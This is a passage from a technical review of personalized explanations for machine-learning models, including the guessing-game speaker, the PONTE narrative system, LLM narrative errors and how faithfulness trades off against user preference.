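P_L(ŷ | u) = softmax( ξ(u) / (τ · KL(g(u) ‖ π) + 1) )

where ξ(u) is the listener's raw score for each possible prediction, KL measures how far the actual mix is from the preferred one, and τ sets how much this matters. A poor match makes the listener less certain. With two possible predictions whose raw scores differ by 3, a listener who gets the preferred mix gives the higher one a probability of 95%. If τ · KL is 2, the difference shrinks to 1 and the probability falls to 73%. The speaker never sees π, but lists with the wrong mix lose more comparisons.

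For the X-rays, a radiologist helped the team translate the 12 medical findings into plainer terms, which brought the vocabulary to 20 claims. The simulated doctor preferred the medical terms, and the simulated patient preferred the plain ones. Because there were fewer plain terms than medical ones, the speaker couldn't adapt by translating word for word. For the birds, one listener wanted all six topics covered, while another wanted only claims about the head, colour and patterns. The team reasoned that most people would struggle to judge a bird's bill, tail or overall shape.

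In every case, the speaker's lists moved much closer to the preferred mix, and the listener's accuracy stayed about the same. This shows that DPO can train the speaker to follow a preference using only comparisons. As with AlignXAI and PREF-XAI, though, the simulated users followed a formula that the researchers wrote. The simulated patient reads medical terms with a little less confidence, whereas a real patient may not understand "pneumothorax" at all.

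Each kind of listener also needs its own speaker. Training one for six-claim bird explanations took four to eight hours on a single graphics processor, and training one for ImageNet took 21 to 31 hours. Training a separate speaker is practical for groups such as doctors and patients, but not for every individual. The team leaves to future work a speaker that can adapt to several listeners.

### Forty people and five birds

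Teneggi and colleagues then replaced the listener network with people. They recruited 40 participants through Prolific and taught them to recognize five species, labelled Bird A to Bird E so that names like "black and white warbler" wouldn't reveal the answer. Participants had to pass three quizzes before the trials. In each of 20 trials, they read a list of claims about a bird without seeing it and chose one of the five species. The lists came from the literal speaker, the pragmatic speaker, the topic speaker (trained for the listener who wanted only head, colour and patterns), V-IP and a random speaker.

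Overall, participants did better with the pragmatic speakers' lists, especially the topic speaker's. The table compares the paper's detailed results for three species with the accuracy of the listener networks.

| Species | Pragmatic speaker: network | Pragmatic speaker: people | Topic speaker: network | Topic speaker: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | 100% | 52% | 96% | 79% |
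| Wilson warbler | 83% | 60% | 96% | 36% |
| Black and white warbler | 100% | 71% | 87% | 94% |

People did worse than the networks in five of the six comparisons, even though they chose among only five species and the networks chose among 200. Each human figure is based on about 32 answers, so it could easily be off by 15 points or more, but that is not enough to explain the gaps of 48 points for the goldfinch and 60 for the Wilson warbler.

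The lists for the goldfinch show what went wrong. The pragmatic speaker mentioned yellow three times but left out the black wings and black forehead, which distinguish the goldfinch from the Wilson warbler, also a yellow bird. The topic speaker included both. The literal speaker didn't mention yellow, and only 6% of answers were right, which is worse than guessing. The listener network presumably succeeded because it had trained on thousands of this speaker's lists and learned what the speaker tended to mention for each species. The participants had no such experience. Feng and Tan had warned about this mismatch between modelled and real listeners.

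The order was reversed for the Wilson warbler. The pragmatic speaker's claims about the bill seem to have helped people, but the topic speaker had learned to leave bills out because of an assumption about what people would find easy. When the pragmatic speaker described the black and white warbler, 18% of answers were "pileated woodpecker", although its list included white underparts, which that woodpecker doesn't have.

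The choice of species also favoured the method. The team selected birds on which the pragmatic listeners had done especially well, while seeking a balance of shared and distinctive traits. Network accuracy on the five species ranged from 83% to 100%, compared with an average of 52.76% across all species with the pragmatic speaker. The study therefore can't show how well people would do with typical explanations.

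The study also did not test personalization, since nobody asked the participants which topics they preferred and everyone saw lists from the same five sources. The result for the topic speaker shows that a restriction chosen by researchers can help people with some birds and hurt them with others. Teneggi and colleagues conclude that collecting data on real people's preferences is important.

### True of the image, but not necessarily used by the classifier

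Teneggi and colleagues say a list has high "fidelity" if its claims are true of the image. This differs from faithfulness and output agreement because the formula doesn't include the classifier.

Ribeiro and colleagues built a wolf and husky classifier that predicted "wolf" when there was snow in the background. To illustrate the difference, the table shows how three claims about a photograph of a wolf would fare in the guessing game.

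| Claim | True of the photograph | Helps the listener guess "wolf" | Used by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has fur | Yes | No | No |
| Has a long muzzle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Snow in the background | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two properties raise the speaker's score, but the third doesn't affect it. The speaker could score equally well by mentioning the muzzle or the snow. If the vocabulary described only the animal, the speaker couldn't mention the snow. In the CUB data, all 312 claims do describe only the bird, so if the classifier relied on branches or water, no explanation could reveal it, however accurate the listener became.

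The paper says that speakers "are free to generate any utterance" as long as it is true, and that this differs fundamentally from methods that look for the concepts a classifier uses. It does offer one safeguard, which is that the speaker works from the classifier's internal features, so it couldn't make reliable claims about colour if those features contained no information about colour. But a classifier can compute information that it doesn't use. For example, its features might record both the muzzle and the snow while its final step uses only the snow.

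As evidence of a closer link, Teneggi and colleagues compared the listener's accuracy with the classifier's accuracy for each class.

| Data set | Speaker | R² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Literal | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| CUB | Pragmatic | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| ImageNet | Literal | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet | Pragmatic | 0.41 | 0.73 |

With the pragmatic speaker, the classifier's accuracy accounts for a quarter of the variation in the listener's accuracy between bird species, and for 41% of the variation between ImageNet classes. The team finds this notable because neither the speaker nor the listener saw the true labels. They conclude that the explanations convey information about the classifier, and that correct predictions are easier to explain than wrong ones.

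The second conclusion is plausible, and it explains the correlation without any link to the classifier's reasons. If the classifier mistakes a wolf on grass for a husky, the speaker has to suggest "husky" using claims that are true of a wolf, so the listener will often fail. Classes with many such mistakes will have low accuracy for both the classifier and the listener. The same pattern would appear even if the speaker always described the animal and never the snow. Some classes are also more distinctive, which makes them easier to recognize and describe. The literal listener was so inaccurate on CUB that its results left little room for a strong correlation.

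### Limiting claims to concepts that matter to the classifier

The remedy that Teneggi and colleagues propose, but leave to future work, is to define fidelity using only concepts that are statistically significant for the classifier's predictions. The tests would come from Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*. They define three ways in which a concept can matter:

- **Globally:** the classifier's output varies with the concept across many images.
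- **Globally, given the other concepts:** the output still varies with the concept once the others are known. For example, "stick" may go along with the prediction "dog" but add nothing once "tail" and "paws" are known.
- **Locally:** for one particular image, fixing this concept in addition to some others changes the distribution of the classifier's outputs.

Each test works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the concept doesn't matter. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each round multiplies it by 1 + vκ, where v is the share staked and κ is the payoff. For a 5% risk of wrongly declaring a concept important, the test stops when wealth reaches 1 / 0.05 = 20. This would take 8 rounds if every bet increased wealth by half, and 17 if every bet increased it by a fifth. Concepts whose tests stop sooner rank as more important.

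These tests would suit personalization well. Teneggi and Sulam let users choose the concepts, and they note that physicians, patients, developers and regulators may each want different ones. A system could first test a patient's plain terms against the classifier, then use preferences to choose among those that passed. Scale would be a problem, since the method was designed for about 20 concepts, while there are 312 claims for the birds and 400 for ImageNet.

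A concept could pass a test even if the classifier did not use it, because the conditional tests only account for concepts on the list. Suppose the classifier relies on snow, "snow" is not on the list, and wolves with long muzzles usually stand in snow. The classifier's output will then vary with the muzzle even after the test has accounted for fur, ears and every other listed trait. "Long muzzle" would pass, and the speaker could keep using it to explain a prediction that depended on the snow. Adding "snow" to the list could correct this, but someone would first have to suspect that the background mattered.

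## Writing personal narratives from attribution scores

The speaker that Teneggi and colleagues trained picks claims from a fixed list. A large language model can instead write ordinary prose and adapt it to one reader without further training. *PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. A language model turns SHAP scores and a counterfactual (a change to the input that would change the prediction) into a short text for a particular reader, and the system checks the text before the reader sees it.

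The language model doesn't have to work out why the explained model made its prediction. Vineis and colleagues cite evidence that language models do this badly. For example, when asked for a minimal counterfactual, they often change too much or fail to change the prediction.

### Four numbers for a reader's style

PONTE stores a reader's preferences as four numbers between 0 and 1.

| Dimension | Near 0 | Near 1 |
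|---|---|---|
| Technicality | Plain language | Figures and specialist terms |
| Verbosity | Brief, loosely connected statements | Continuous prose |
| Depth | Separate statements about single features | How several features act together |
| Actionability | A description of the current decision | Steps towards a different outcome |

PONTE starts a new reader with the preferences of a typical member of their group, such as patients or clinicians. Like AlignXAI, it doesn't learn which features a reader likes to see, but depth and actionability still affect what the text covers.

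The next table gives invented scores for a patient. The model being explained predicts a 62% probability of diabetes, and the scores account for the difference between this prediction and the model's average output of 35%.

| Feature | Value | SHAP score | Value in the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 168 | +0.20 | 168 |
| Body mass index (BMI) | 34 | +0.12 | 27 |
| Age | 29 | −0.06 | 29 |
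| Blood pressure | 72 | −0.02 | 72 |
| Four other features | Various | +0.03 in total | Unchanged |

With a BMI of 27, the model would predict 46%. A patient with preferences of (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8), in the order of the first table, might read:

> The model estimates your risk of diabetes at 62%, partly because of your BMI. If your BMI were 27 instead of 34, the estimate would be 46%.

A clinician with preferences of (0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.2) might read:

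> The predicted probability is 0.62, against a base value of 0.35. Glucose (168 mg/dL) adds 0.20 and BMI (34) adds 0.12, while age (29) subtracts 0.06. With a BMI of 27, the prediction would fall to 0.46.

### Checking, repairing and updating

The language model has to mark figures with tags, so that an ordinary program can find them. PONTE then makes three checks:

- **Numerical faithfulness:** every tagged feature value, SHAP score and probability must match the original to within 0.05.
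- **Completeness:** the text must mention every feature that the counterfactual changes.
- **Style:** a language model rates the text on the four dimensions, and the ratings must be within 0.2 of the reader's preferences.

Suppose a draft for the clinician swaps two scores, giving glucose +0.12 and BMI +0.20. Both are off by 0.08, so the draft fails. PONTE adds the error to a new prompt, and the language model writes another draft, which goes through all the checks again. The system stops after ten failed attempts.

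If the tolerance of 0.05 is an absolute difference, a draft could give blood pressure a score of +0.02 instead of −0.02 and still pass. The text would then say that blood pressure raised the prediction when it lowered it.

An optional step is to look up medical or financial literature to support statements that go beyond the scores, such as why glucose matters. This can prevent false statements about diabetes, but even accurate ones may not describe what the model learned. A good medical reason also makes a score more believable, even when the score is wrong.

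Readers respond to the finished text in their own words. A language model translates the comment into a change Δ between −1 and 1 for each dimension, and PONTE updates the preferences s:

new s = s + 0.2 · Δ, with any result below 0 set to 0 and any above 1 set to 1

If the patient asks to hear more about the reasons, Δ might be (0, 0.5, 1, 0), which would move the preferences to (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8). Each comment can change a dimension by at most 0.2, so raising depth from 0.2 to 0.8 takes at least three comments.

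### Results with and without the checks

Vineis and colleagues tested PONTE on a diabetes data set and on loans from the company LendingClub. A small neural network made the predictions in both cases. Two language models, Kimi-k2.5 and GPT-OSS-20b, wrote the narratives. The baseline used the same prompts and scores but kept the first draft. The table shows the share of narratives that passed each check, first for the baseline and then for PONTE.

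| Data and language model | Numbers | Completeness | Style | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, Kimi | 99% to 100% | 80% to 99% | 96% to 99% | 1.18 |
| Diabetes, GPT-OSS | 97% to 100% | 95% to 97% | 39% to 94% | 1.78 |
| Loans, Kimi | 99% to 100% | 88% to 98% | 97% to 99% | 1.12 |
| Loans, GPT-OSS | 96% to 100% | 91% to 98% | 86% to 99% | 1.82 |

Between 1% and 5% of PONTE's runs never passed all three checks. First drafts rarely contained a wrong number, so most of the improvement was in completeness and style.

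Some of that improvement comes from PONTE's design, because it rewrites each text until the text passes the same checks used to score it. If each draft had a 39% chance of passing the style check, at least one of ten independent drafts would pass more than 99% of the time, even without feedback. The number of steps is better evidence that the feedback helps. Redrafting without feedback would take about 2.5 attempts on average, compared with PONTE's 1.78, assuming PONTE's figure includes the first draft.

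In another test, a language model simulated a reader with a target style and commented on each narrative. PONTE reached the target in 94% to 98% of runs, after an average of 1.9 rounds. The number of rounds was about the same for all simulated readers, but the lay readers' targets were closer to the starting point. Vineis and colleagues report that lay readers needed nearly twice as many rounds per unit of distance as professionals and suggest that lay preferences need finer adjustment, but the shorter distance explains the higher ratio.

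### Can readers recognize the intended style?

Three people then replaced the simulated reader, each playing a set persona. On the loan data they always reached the target, after an average of 2.0 rounds. On the diabetes data they reached it in 75% of runs, after an average of 2.33 rounds, which would fit one failure in four runs.

Another 17 people read narratives written for a patient, a clinician, a loan applicant and a bank officer, and rated the technicality, verbosity, depth and actionability of each as low, medium or high. Vineis and colleagues scored how well these ratings matched the intended style, from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.86 for technicality, 0.78 for verbosity, 0.73 for actionability and 0.69 for depth. Random ratings would score 0.50 when the intended level was low or high and 0.67 when it was medium, so readers recognized depth only moderately well. Two independently written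 versions of each narrative scored about the same overall (0.78 and 0.75).

The participants, nine of whom had a background in computer science, played roles and did not say which style they wanted for themselves. The survey therefore shows that PONTE can produce a style that readers recognize, but not that readers benefit from getting the style they prefer. Most participants found the narratives clear and satisfactory, though the four from economics or finance were less positive.

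Good ratings are weak evidence that narratives improve decisions. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people judge incomes or students' results with an AI's advice. Adding a narrative explanation did not make their judgments more accurate. With neutrally worded narratives, they followed the advice more often, and much of the increase came from following wrong advice. The language model was explaining its own predictions, not SHAP scores.

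*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used SHAP scores but tested the narratives on language models instead of human readers. The models estimated how far off an energy forecast was. Their estimates were right 39% of the time with a well-written narrative and 42% of the time with the same information but no narrative, a difference that was not significant.

### From the model to the scores

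A narrative can be wrong because it misstates the scores or because the scores misrepresent the model. PONTE checks only whether the text matches the scores, which Vineis and colleagues assume are reliable. If SHAP had wrongly given glucose a score of +0.20, PONTE would reject any draft that gave the correct figure.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples of models for which even exactly calculated SHAP scores are misleading. Irrelevant features can receive credit or rank above relevant ones.

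Attribution methods often disagree, so the choice of method can also change the narrative. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to a model that predicts loan defaults. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features, but SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh. A narrative based on SHAP and one based on LIME could therefore give different main reasons, even if each matched its own scores perfectly.

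### From the scores to the text

*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) proposes a broader check than PONTE's, which does not check direction or rank separately. A language model extracts the value, direction and rank that the narrative gives each feature, and a program compares them with the SHAP table.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) used this method to test how well five language models explained 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, employment and education. The table shows the share of correct statements.

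| Language model | Values | Directions | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

The two smallest models got most values right but more than a fifth of the directions wrong. In 86% of all direction errors, the narrative presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. For example, one to five years of work experience counted in employees' favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 narratives. Such errors are hard to notice because they make the decision sound reasonable.

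Checking a narrative's numbers can't catch errors if the narrative has no numbers. Pratama and Tseng told a small language model to avoid numerals when explaining why an applicant was a high risk. The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount. The narrative attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and reason for borrowing, all of which had lowered the predicted risk. It didn't mention the size of the loan, which had by far the largest score. This single case doesn't show how often such errors happen.

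Texts for lay readers often leave out numbers on purpose. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) built XstrAI, which writes separate narratives for patients, clinicians and data scientists from the same SHAP scores. The patient versions omit feature values. One draft listed hypertension and gender as reasons for a positive stroke prediction, though both had lowered the prediction. XstrAI's reviewer, which is also a language model, caught the mistake.

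Language models sometimes make mistakes when reviewing explanations. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026), the second-best reviewing model correctly accepted or rejected 90% of another model's explanations.

Improving the style can also introduce errors. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, started with 100 narratives, about 30 of which had a wrong value, direction or rank. After two rounds of corrections by Claude Sonnet 4.5, only 3 still had errors. When another program also suggested ways to make the prose smoother, 25 to 28 had errors, partly because it suggested grouping similar features, which changed their order. PONTE rechecks the numbers after every revision, but it would miss a change in order.

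### Omission, order and emphasis

The patient's narrative about BMI has correct numbers and passes the completeness check, but it leaves out glucose, the feature with the largest score. It passes because PONTE only requires a narrative to mention the features that the counterfactual changes, which here is just BMI. A reader can still see a word that has been greyed out, but this patient has no sign that glucose mattered.

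The patient's preference for actionable text makes this omission more likely, because such text focuses on whatever the counterfactual changes. Such text could also mislead the patient about their health. The counterfactual shows that the model would predict a lower risk for someone with a lower BMI, not that losing weight would reduce this patient's risk by 16 percentage points. XstrAI's reviewer is meant to reject narratives that give lifestyle advice.

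*NEURON* (2026), a system for explaining clinical predictions, uses a better measure of completeness. It divides the sum of the absolute SHAP scores for the features in the text by the sum for all features. NEURON's narratives covered 94% by this measure. If the four other features all have positive scores, the patient's narrative covers 0.12 / 0.43 ≈ 28% and the clinician's covers 88%. A short text could include this figure, or at least state that it omits the most important feature.

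Order and emphasis can mislead even when nothing is missing. The sentence "The main reason is your BMI (+0.12), though glucose also played a part (+0.20)" gives both scores correctly, so PONTE's numerical check would accept it. A clinician might notice that glucose has the larger score, but a patient reading a version without scores could not.

He and Martens found a narrative that listed four features in the right order but introduced the least important one with "most critically". Their program detected a ranking error but returned an instruction to reorder the sentences, which were already in order, so the misleading phrase stayed. In related work, Musicco and colleagues measure how far a narrative raises or lowers features the reader can act on, compared with their SHAP ranking. The same measure could show whether PONTE's actionability setting makes such features seem more important than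 they are.

A narrative's content can also depend on who it is about. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained less to non-white law school applicants when the prompt disclosed their race. It mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 28.0% when the prompt withheld race. This was partly because it used some of the limited space to assure applicants that race had played no role.

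Tone varied too, with GPT-4.1 writing less positively about girls' school records when the prompt described the girls as boys. PONTE's four preferences don't include race or sex, but a designer might add such details to make narratives more personal. The designer could test whether a detail affects the narrative by changing only that detail and keeping the scores fixed, as Van den Bulck and colleagues did.

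## Tests of whether personalized explanations stay faithful

PONTE compares its text with SHAP scores but not with the model being explained. The table lists PONTE and eight other systems, along with the link to the model that researchers tested in each, if any.

| System | What it personalizes | Source of the feedback | Link to the model that researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective explanations (Lai and colleagues) | Which of LIME's words stay coloured | About 80 online participants | None reported |
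| KISM (Jeyasothy and colleagues) | How much weight familiar features get | Simulated users | Error of the linear model on altered copies of the input |
| CafGa (Boyle and colleagues) | Which words share a score | Ten people | Deletion and insertion curves |
| AlignXAI (Amare) | Which attribution comes first | Simulated users | A correctness score for each candidate, but no results for the recommended ones |
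| PREF-XAI (Greco and colleagues) | Which rules come first | Simulated users | Agreement with the network's outputs on the data |
| Driving program (Silva and colleagues) | The format | 60 people | None, as the researchers wrote the explanations by hand |
| Ardent (Chan and colleagues) | The order of explanations | Simulated clinicians and volunteers | None reported |
| Guessing game (Teneggi and colleagues) | Which claims about an image to make | Simulated listeners | Whether a listener could recover the prediction |
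| PONTE (Vineis and colleagues) | The style of a text | A simulated reader and three people | Whether the text matched the SHAP scores and the counterfactual |

Only the KISM experiments compared personalized and standard explanations on the same measure across several data sets. The personalized ones always fitted the model less well, with error increases ranging from 3% to almost threefold, but the users were simulated. CafGa had real users and a suitable measure, but Boyle and colleagues report fidelity scores only for one developer's example, not for the explanations their ten participants built. So none of the nine studies measured how real people's preferences affected faithfulness.

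The studies also use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" to mean different things, such as agreement with a network's outputs in PREF-XAI and correct numbers in PONTE. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026), on explanations of recommendations, proposes extending faithfulness "from model parameters to user preferences". An explanation could then become more "faithful" by matching what users like. Consistency with a user's preferences is worth measuring, but combining it with faithfulness to the model in a single score would hide any conflict between the two.

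### Omission, choice and generation

Personalization can make an explanation misleading in three ways, and each needs a different test.

**Omission** can mislead even if everything in the explanation is correct. Selective explanations grey out words, and PONTE can leave out the feature with the largest score. A program can test for this by removing the highlighted features from the input and measuring how much the prediction weakens. In the invented film review "A dull horror film", "horror" contributed 0.5 to the negative prediction and "dull" 0.1. If the effects add up, removing both words weakens the prediction by 0.6. If "horror" is greyed out, the test removes only "dull", and the prediction weakens by only 0.1. Omission is the easiest problem to fix, because the system can let the reader see the full list of features.

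**Choosing among unequally faithful explanations** is harder for a reader to notice, since every candidate looks complete. AlignXAI, PREF-XAI, Ardent and KISM can all favour an explanation that is less faithful to the model than another they could have shown. A test for this compares the chosen explanation with the standard one, or with the most faithful candidate.

**Generated claims** may not describe what the model relied on. For example, an explanation might attribute a "wolf" prediction to the animal's long muzzle when the classifier had relied on snow. To test that claim, someone would have to edit the muzzle or the snow and run the classifier again.

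PONTE combines omission with generation, and its text can be no more faithful than the SHAP table. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues explicitly state this condition for their own check. The program by He and Martens uses suitably narrow wording, describing an error-free narrative as "100% faithful to the SHAP table".

SHAP scores vary widely in how well they describe a model. *FairFRESH* (2026), a system that recommends food to households, compared each component's score with the loss when that component was removed. The correlation was 0.763 for Shapley values and 0.597 for Banzhaf values, a related method. The test removed components the same way the scoring method did, which probably raised the correlations.

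A harder test gave much worse results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) changed 116 features inside a language model and measured the effects. SHAP's scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with the features' importance, and −0.05 with the direction of their effects, which is indistinguishable from zero. These features are internal to the model, unlike the columns of a loan application, so the result may not carry over to the models that PONTE explains.

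### Weighted sums and minimum standards

Suppose a system can measure both the faithfulness F(e) of a candidate explanation e and the user's preference for it, P(e). It could combine them in two ways:

weighted sum: maximize w · F(e) + (1 − w) · P(e)

minimum standard: maximize P(e), where F(e) ≥ m

The weight w sets how much faithfulness counts, and m is the lowest acceptable faithfulness. The table applies both designs to two invented candidates.

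| Candidate | Faithfulness | Preference | Equal weights (w = 0.5) | Minimum of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.600 | Chosen |
| B | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.675, chosen | Rejected |

With equal weights, B wins because the user's preference for it makes up for its low faithfulness. A would win only if w, the weight on faithfulness, were above about 0.57. Under the minimum standard, A wins however much the user likes B, because B is not faithful enough.

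A weighted sum also depends on the scale of the preferences. Halving every preference score would make A win by 0.525 to 0.438, even though the user's wishes had not changed. This is a practical problem for utilities learned with the Bradley-Terry model. If a user picks B over A four times in five, B's utility is about 1.4 higher than A's. If the user picks B 19 times in 20, the difference is 2.9. Unless the program rescales the utilities, users who choose more consistently will get less faithful explanations.

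A minimum standard avoids this problem but creates a sharp cutoff. With a minimum of 0.7, a third candidate with a faithfulness of 0.69 and a preference of 0.90 would lose to A, which is somewhat more faithful but much less popular. The program's estimate of faithfulness could easily be off by more than 0.01 if it tried only a few altered inputs. When there are many candidates, the program will often have overestimated the faithfulness of those that barely pass, so it should measure the winner's faithfulness again on new inputs.

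The right minimum is also hard to determine because a score of 0.7 has no fixed meaning. The Shapley values in *FairFRESH* would pass a minimum correlation of 0.7, but the Banzhaf values would fail, as would SHAP for the language model's features. The definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires a designer to choose the changes to the input and the tolerance for error before a minimum means anything. An average can also hide a serious fault, since an explanation might predict the effects of nine features perfectly and be wrong only about race.

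A test can limit how much personalization reduces faithfulness, instead of setting an absolute threshold. With a limit of 10% more error than ordinary LIME, for example, KISM's average results would have passed on the half-moons and Boston data and failed on the breast cancer data. Such a limit doesn't help if the standard explanation is already poor.

### A minimum applied to output agreement

Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail study was an early demonstration that a minimum standard for faithfulness can fail to protect users if it measures only agreement with a model's outputs.

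They assumed that a student would trust a model if its explanation included the features the student wanted, left out the ones the student rejected, and agreed with the model often enough. This is close to maximizing preference while requiring a minimum level of agreement with the model. From the rules without rejected features, their program chose the one with the highest weighted sum of simplicity, agreement with the model and number of wanted features.

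The data covered about 32,000 defendants, with 37 features for each. The researchers built three explanations of the same model and showed each of 41 law students either one of these or the model's actual rules. They then asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Previous jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Students who trusted the model |
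|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 2 | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 3 | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Leaving out race and gender accounted for most of the difference. Adding the wanted features had no visible effect while race and gender were still included, and the gap between 70% and 88% is only about two students. All three explanations would have met a 97% minimum for agreement. The researchers had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently didn't prevent the effect.

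Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved when such an explanation must exist. In simplified terms, add up three quantities:

- the error of the best unrestricted explanation
- twice the error of the best model that avoids the rejected features, measured against the original model
- the extra error from also requiring an acceptable explanation of that restricted model

If the total is within the error that users tolerate, an acceptable but misleading explanation exists. For example, errors of 1%, 1% and 0.5% give a total of 1 + 2 × 1 + 0.5 = 3.5%, so requiring at least 95% agreement would not rule out such an explanation. The restricted model's error is small when other features, such as a postcode, contain the same information as the rejected ones.

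Raising the minimum therefore helps little when features are strongly correlated. Letting users explore several explanations, as in the small follow-up study, seems more promising. For instance, the software could show separate rules for defendants of different races, which would restore the information removed to suit the user's preference.

### Criteria that reverse each other's rankings

Measuring faithfulness by changing the input is better than measuring output agreement alone, but researchers do this in several ways. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common criteria. Let s(x) be the model's score for its prediction on input x, and R the features that an explanation selects as important:

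comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)

infidelity = average of ( φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important features should weaken the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, because those features alone should preserve the prediction. Infidelity, which resembles AutoXAI's fidelity test, evaluates a full list of attribution scores φ. It measures the squared error in the effect that φ predicts for each change I to the input, so it should also be low.

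The researchers built a four-feature model to show that the criteria can disagree. Its prediction has a score of 20, and removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For infidelity, each change removes a single feature. The other two criteria use the two features with the highest attribution scores.

| Attribution scores | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
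|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each criterion ranks a different explanation first. Features 3 and 4 act as substitutes, so removing either one loses at most 2 points, but removing both loses 19. Infidelity does not measure this joint effect when it removes one feature at a time, whereas comprehensiveness does because it removes the pair. Sufficiency ranks features 2 and 3 first because they retain 7 points on their own, compared with 6 for features 3 and 4 and 1 for features 1 and 2.

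This constructed example shows that such reversals are possible, not that they are common. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria conflict because "faithful" leaves several choices open, including what the explanation claims about the model and which altered inputs are relevant to that claim. The intended use can settle some of these choices. In the United States, for example, lenders who reject an applicant must state the principal reasons. The researchers examined a bank's proposed method for selecting those reasons and found that the legal setting justified some of the method's choices but left others open.

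Personalization makes the problem worse because different readers may receive different claims. "These two features were enough for the decision" calls for a sufficiency test, while "without these two features, the decision would have been weaker" calls for a comprehensiveness test. If an applicant receives one claim and an auditor the other, designers can't compare the two explanations on a single scale. Designers should also choose the criteria before collecting preferences. Otherwise they could pick whichever criterion the most popular explanation passes.

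### Satisfaction and agreement with annotations

User satisfaction is much easier to measure than faithfulness, but it can fail to reflect even large differences in explanation quality. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested this with a program that taught chess tactics. When a participant made a wrong move in practice, the program recommended a better one. One group received no explanation for the recommendation, another received an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third received a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Participants then solved up to five test puzzles without help.

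| Explanations | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

Participants scored higher the faster they solved a puzzle and the fewer moves they used. In the test, those who had received useful explanations did significantly better than those who had received empty ones (p = 0.02). But the three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the program (p = 0.85) or with the practice (p = 0.50), or in how they rated the program's ability to explain (p = 0.21).

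Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more satisfaction than none, so the data don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that most explanations increase satisfaction regardless of quality. With only about 30 people per group, the study also can't show that satisfaction was equal. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have annoyed participants by briefly blurring the rest of the screen. People who learned more from their explanations didn't rate them noticeably higher, so training a program on such ratings would have done little to make it favor the useful explanations.

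The chess explanations were written by hand and were about good moves, so the study tested usefulness rather than faithfulness. Li and Yin provide more direct evidence, because their 1,189 participants were about as satisfied with the manipulated attribution scores as with those from LIME or SHAP.

Some researchers replace ratings with annotations, in which experts mark the part of an image that should matter. A program then measures how well an attribution matches the marks. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) found that the result depends heavily on how the program measures the match.

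Suppose an expert marks four pixels in an image. One attribution highlights a single pixel inside the marked area. Another highlights all four plus two outside, with its highest score on one of the outside pixels. A measure that checks only the highest-scoring pixel gives the first attribution 1 and the second 0. A measure of overlap gives the first 1/4 and the second 4/6, so the two measures rank the attributions in opposite orders.

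Karagoz and colleagues compared four attribution methods on four data sets, using different measures and annotations drawn as regions, boundaries, boxes or points. They compared "soft" measures, which use the full range of scores, with "hard" ones, which first divide the pixels into highlighted and unhighlighted. The rank correlation between soft and hard results was 0.67 on simple artificial images, 0.42 on brain scans and −0.17 on chest scans. On the chest scans, the best-fitting kind of annotation changed for three of the four methods.

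A designer can therefore raise the measured agreement without changing the explanation. Karagoz and colleagues also state that even high alignment does not establish faithfulness.

### Predicting the model on changed inputs

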